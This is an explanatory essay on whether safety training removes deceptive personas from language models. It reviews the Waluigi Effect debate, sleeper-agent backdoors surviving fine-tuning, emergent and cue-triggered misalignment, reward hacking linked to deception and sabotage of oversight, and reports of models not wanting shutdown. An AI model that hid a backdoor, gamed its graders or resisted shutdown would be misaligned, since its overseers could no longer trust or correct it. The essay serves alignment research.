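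Training a model to apologise after every mistake makes its apologies weaker evidence of its character, because it may then apologise whichever character it is playing. Without this training, an apology after a bad reply is some evidence of a sincere character, since villains seldom apologise and mean it. The model's conduct over the next hundred turns is better evidence, including turns in which another bad act would be easy and useful.

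## Whether training on good behaviour removes deceivers

A developer can try to remove deceivers before any user starts a conversation. Nardo thought that RLHF, the usual way of making a chatbot polite, would fail at this, and *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* calls it an "irreparably inadequate" solution to AI alignment. If training rewards a chatbot for insulting croissants, for example, some deceivers that secretly love croissants will still insult them during grading, because admitting the truth would be out of character. These deceivers earn the same scores as a sincere character, so training keeps both.

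### What grading can change

Keeping deceivers is different from making them stronger. To see the difference, suppose that training changes only the characters' weights, and that each round multiplies a character's weight by $a_c$, the share of its replies that the graders accept:

$$w_c^{\text{new}} \;\propto\; w_c^{\text{old}} \times a_c$$

Suppose the sincere Bob starts with 60% of the weight, a deceiver who never slips in front of a grader with 10%, and an openly rude Bob, whose replies the graders always reject, with 30%. Training removes the rude Bob and leaves the sincere one with 86% and the deceiver with 14%. The deceiver's weight has gone up, but the sincere Bob still has six times as much. If the deceiver instead slipped and praised croissants on 5% of graded turns, 100 rounds would cut his weight to about 0.1%.

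Grading therefore removes deceivers who behave badly while being graded, but doesn't change how likely the others are relative to the sincere character. Nardo wrote that RLHF "selects for" deceivers along with sincere characters, which is true only in that both become more likely relative to the rude Bob.

In the comments, Charles Foster observed that a character who imitates the sincere one and later rants about toaster ovens would also get good feedback, yet nobody worries about that character. It presumably never behaved differently from the sincere character during training, so training never strengthened it relative to the sincere one. Foster asked what would cause deceivers, unlike this character, to become stronger relative to the sincere one.

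One reply described a thought experiment with a thousand characters, in which RLHF removes the ones that misbehave and the rest see this and become deceptive to survive. But characters in a language model don't watch each other being trained. As another commenter objected, training adjusts a single network in small steps and doesn't select among separate characters.

A later commenter suggested a more concrete way that training on good behaviour could strengthen bad behaviour. Suppose some internal quantity $X$ is positive in every training conversation, and the model's good conduct is proportional to it, say $kX$. Training rewards good conduct and raises $k$ from 1 to 3. If an odd prompt then makes $X$ equal to −1, the model's conduct is −3 instead of −1, so training has strengthened bad behaviour that never appeared in training. The commenter had tested parts of this. A small agent trained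 to balance a pole became incompetent when one of its inputs moved far from its training value, and some neurons in GPT-2 changed sign in response to unusual prompts. Somebody replied that incompetence is the absence of good conduct, not its opposite. That objection is right about the pole experiment, but the mechanism is still possible, and it would be an exception to Foster's rule.

Nardo also cited empirical evidence from Perez and colleagues, who had found that larger models and models with more RLHF more often expressed certain tendencies, such as not wanting to be shut down. These tendencies were mostly thought to be preconditions for deception, so finding them is weaker evidence than finding deceivers. Nardo's other evidence was early signs that RLHF makes models fall into attractors more easily, but Foster pointed out that the models showing these signs had not gone through RLHF.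 Many people on the forum suspected that Bing had received little or no RLHF, in which case its behaviour is no evidence that RLHF makes chatbots worse.

### Deceit that researchers planted

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether a deceiver could survive training. They trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the text and then to do something harmful. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good replies), RLHF, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and train against it.

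In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better. This may have happened because a model at first also misbehaved on phrases that resembled its trigger. Testers would find some of those phrases and train the misbehaviour away, leaving a model that reacts only to the exact trigger. Such a model looks safer in every test that doesn't include the trigger.

The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues confirms the part of Nardo's argument that Foster's objection does not refute. A character who behaves perfectly while graded can survive the grading, as the deceivers who wait for a trigger phrase did. But Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained their models to deceive. They did not measure how much weight ordinary pretraining gives to such a character, and if that weight is one in a million, the character's survival matters much less.

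### Bad training that spreads

Training can also bring out a bad character that nobody deliberately trained into the model. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, trained on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. The model still behaves well in some of its answers.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which excluded absurd answers as incoherent,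 rather than from subtle errors looking more like malice.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour. One of these seems to represent a toxic persona. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from those of the retrained models suppressed their misbehaviour. Its activity also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before any misbehaviour appeared in sampled answers, so it could serve as an early warning. It might not reveal a planted deceiver before the trigger appears, however, because a dormant character might leave the feature inactive.

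In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. Steering a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and steering the other way returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

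So far, this fits Nardo's picture rather well. Models learn about villains from stories, and a little bad conduct can lead a model to act like one. But training on the stories did not reliably make the models misbehave, whereas training on questions and answers with the same content did. Apparently, a model can be trained on stories about villains without its own character becoming one, and the change requires examples in which the assistant talks like a villain.

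### How few good examples reversed it

Wang and colleagues report that training on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. The examples didn't have to be about the same subject. This would be very surprising if one bad act permanently ruled out the sincere character.

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't matter, so 200 good examples could outweigh 6,000 bad ones only if each good example counted more than 30 times as much, or if the bad ones had only just made the bad character more likely. But Step 3 of Nardo's argument requires a bad act to count for far more than a good one. Fine-tuning may not weigh its examples as evidence, though. The most recent examples may have more influence on the network, in which case the speed of the reversal is weak evidence about either character's weight.

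Realignment may also be slower than Wang and colleagues' results suggest. In the experiments described in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), it also seemed almost immediate at first, but the researchers later traced most of this effect to differences in response length. The experiments don't establish that Wang and colleagues' data had the same flaw. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles, which is still evidence against the idea of an absorbing state.

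### Removed or hidden

A model that passes its tests after retraining may have lost the bad character, or it may now show that character only in situations the tests don't cover. To look for such situations, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat. The models could look aligned on the usual questions but still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained a cue related to code, such as an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. This could happen even after 10,000 good examples, fifty times as many as Wang and colleagues needed to remove the misalignment, apparently completely.

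Mixing the good and bad examples gave the same result. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the same set of questions, with and without the coding instruction.

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Usual questions | With the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

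A training mix with only 10% good chat was enough to make GPT-4o appear well behaved on ordinary questions, but cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly reduced its misbehaviour when the cue was present. This suggests that the quick cures may happen because a few chat examples are enough to teach a model to treat chat as a different situation from coding, without unlearning what it does when coding.

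This model isn't necessarily a deceiver in Nardo's sense. A deceiver behaves well because it knows that somebody is watching, and a request for a Python string is not evidence that nobody is. The request only resembles the bad training data, and a model with a bad habit tied to code would respond to the same cue without hiding anything.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that were poisonous only when they contained fish or seafood. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The harmful behaviour had spread beyond recipes but was still tied to fish and the sea. A model that had learned to behave badly around fish would do this, whereas it would be odd for a deceptive character to reveal itself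 only in that context.

For a developer, the two are about equally worrying. Suppose 5% of requests contain a coding cue and 22.3% of the answers to those are misaligned. Then 1.1% of all answers are misaligned for this reason alone, and the usual tests miss it. (The test questions invite bad answers, so the real figure would probably be lower.)

### When cheating earns a higher score

Foster's question about the causal path has a good answer if the graders can be fooled. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing its job. When this works, a character who cheats scores higher than a sincere one, so training favours him.

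Suppose the sincere character passes 80% of the tasks and the cheat passes 90%. Each round multiplies the odds on the cheat by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If he starts with 1% of the weight, he has 78% after 50 rounds. A deceiver who only matches the sincere character's scores gains no weight this way.

Experiments disagree about how broadly reward hacking misaligns a model. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks caused no broad misalignment, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported broader misalignment from reward hacking. They then applied RLHF, and according to Dubiński and colleagues the model remained misaligned in some contexts. Their experiment is closer to real practice than the fish recipes, and it is the best support here for Nardo's warning that RLHF can make a chatbot look better than it is.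 But it doesn't show that the model was disguising its misalignment, because the remaining bad conduct could be a habit that RLHF missed.

Inoculation prompting is a remedy that follows almost directly from the mixture of characters. Developers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is allowed. Cheating with permission is poor evidence of a bad character, as is writing a villain's speech on request. Dubiński and colleagues confirm that this prevents misalignment on ordinary questions, but the permission then becomes a cue that brings out bad behaviour. Harmless instructions of a similar form also bring it out, even ones with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs, or including its reasoning, reduced the problem without eliminating it.

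### Pretraining on accounts of well-behaved AI

One commenter proposed training models on examples of assistants that correct their own small lapses. In 2023, the commenter predicted that the collapse into deceivers either wasn't real or would mostly go away with such training. The commenter was annoyed that Bing's hostile transcripts had already got into the training data.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested something close to this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only what the text said about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. They then gave each model two sets of scenarios, thousands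 in total, with two possible actions in each, and recorded how often it chose the misaligned one. The added documents covered the situations in the first set but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

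The commenter's annoyance seems justified, since removing ordinary discussion of AI lowered misalignment. Adding good examples lowered it much more, and the difference remained after post-training. With a system prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

Puzzlingly, the model trained on extra accounts of bad AI did better after post-training than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has been trained on accounts of it. This resembles Foster's principle that training can only act on what a model expresses. But his reasoning doesn't directly apply, because their post-training used fixed examples instead of grading the model's own replies.

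These figures support the commenter's general idea that a model can learn to expect good conduct from AI assistants. They don't test the prediction about collapse, because every question was a single choice between two described actions, and a deceiver would choose the good one. The documents also differ from those the commenter had in mind. They often show an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it, rather than doing something wrong and then recovering. A better test would be to run long conversations with each model and count the bad turns and the returns to good behaviour. This is feasible because the models are public and their context window holds 16,384 tokens, or about 160 turns of 100 tokens.

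Good pretraining did not protect against bad training later. When Tice and colleagues tested whether their models resisted emergent misalignment, the results were negative.

### Writing the good character into pretraining

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, went further by inserting short first-person reflections, written in the voice of the future assistant, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Half of these documents, by token count, were harmful and half were harmless. In each reflection, the assistant comments on the preceding text in light of a written set of values. The same special marker introduces each reflection and, later, the assistant's replies in chat.

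Researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and compared reflections spread through all of pretraining with the same reflections added only near the end. Early reflections changed the models' ranking of values, putting truthfulness and justice first, and led to safer choices in moral dilemmas unlike the training data. Late reflections had neither effect. On these dilemmas, starting early gave an advantage of 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a smaller model trained on less text. Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks.

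Tice and colleagues had found that the timing of good examples mattered little. After post-training, their models chose badly 13.2% of the time with good examples throughout and 15.2% with good examples only at the very end. The two studies measured different things, so both may be right. Late training may be enough to change choices that resemble the added text, while changing more general values may take longer.

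In an earlier post on the same project (May 2026), the team reported that a smaller model with early reflections gave in to 1.7% of attacks on average, 63% fewer than a comparable model without them. But the benefit disappeared when post-training used a different marker for the assistant's replies. Presumably the good character was still in the model, but post-training had attached the assistant to another character. The team calls this the persona binding problem.

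They also tried deleting the direction in the model's activations that controls refusals, and the model with the reflections was the most vulnerable. They admit that the new persona is still one among many, and that steering the model towards the others may be easy. Filtering harmful documents out of pretraining, which might have made the other characters safer, did not make the models safer.

If a model is treated as a mixture of characters, training on good behaviour adds a sincere character with a large weight and leaves the old characters in place. A model that loses the sincere character mid-conversation could have learned little about recovering it from the August paper's post-training data, because every conversation in that data was a single turn long.
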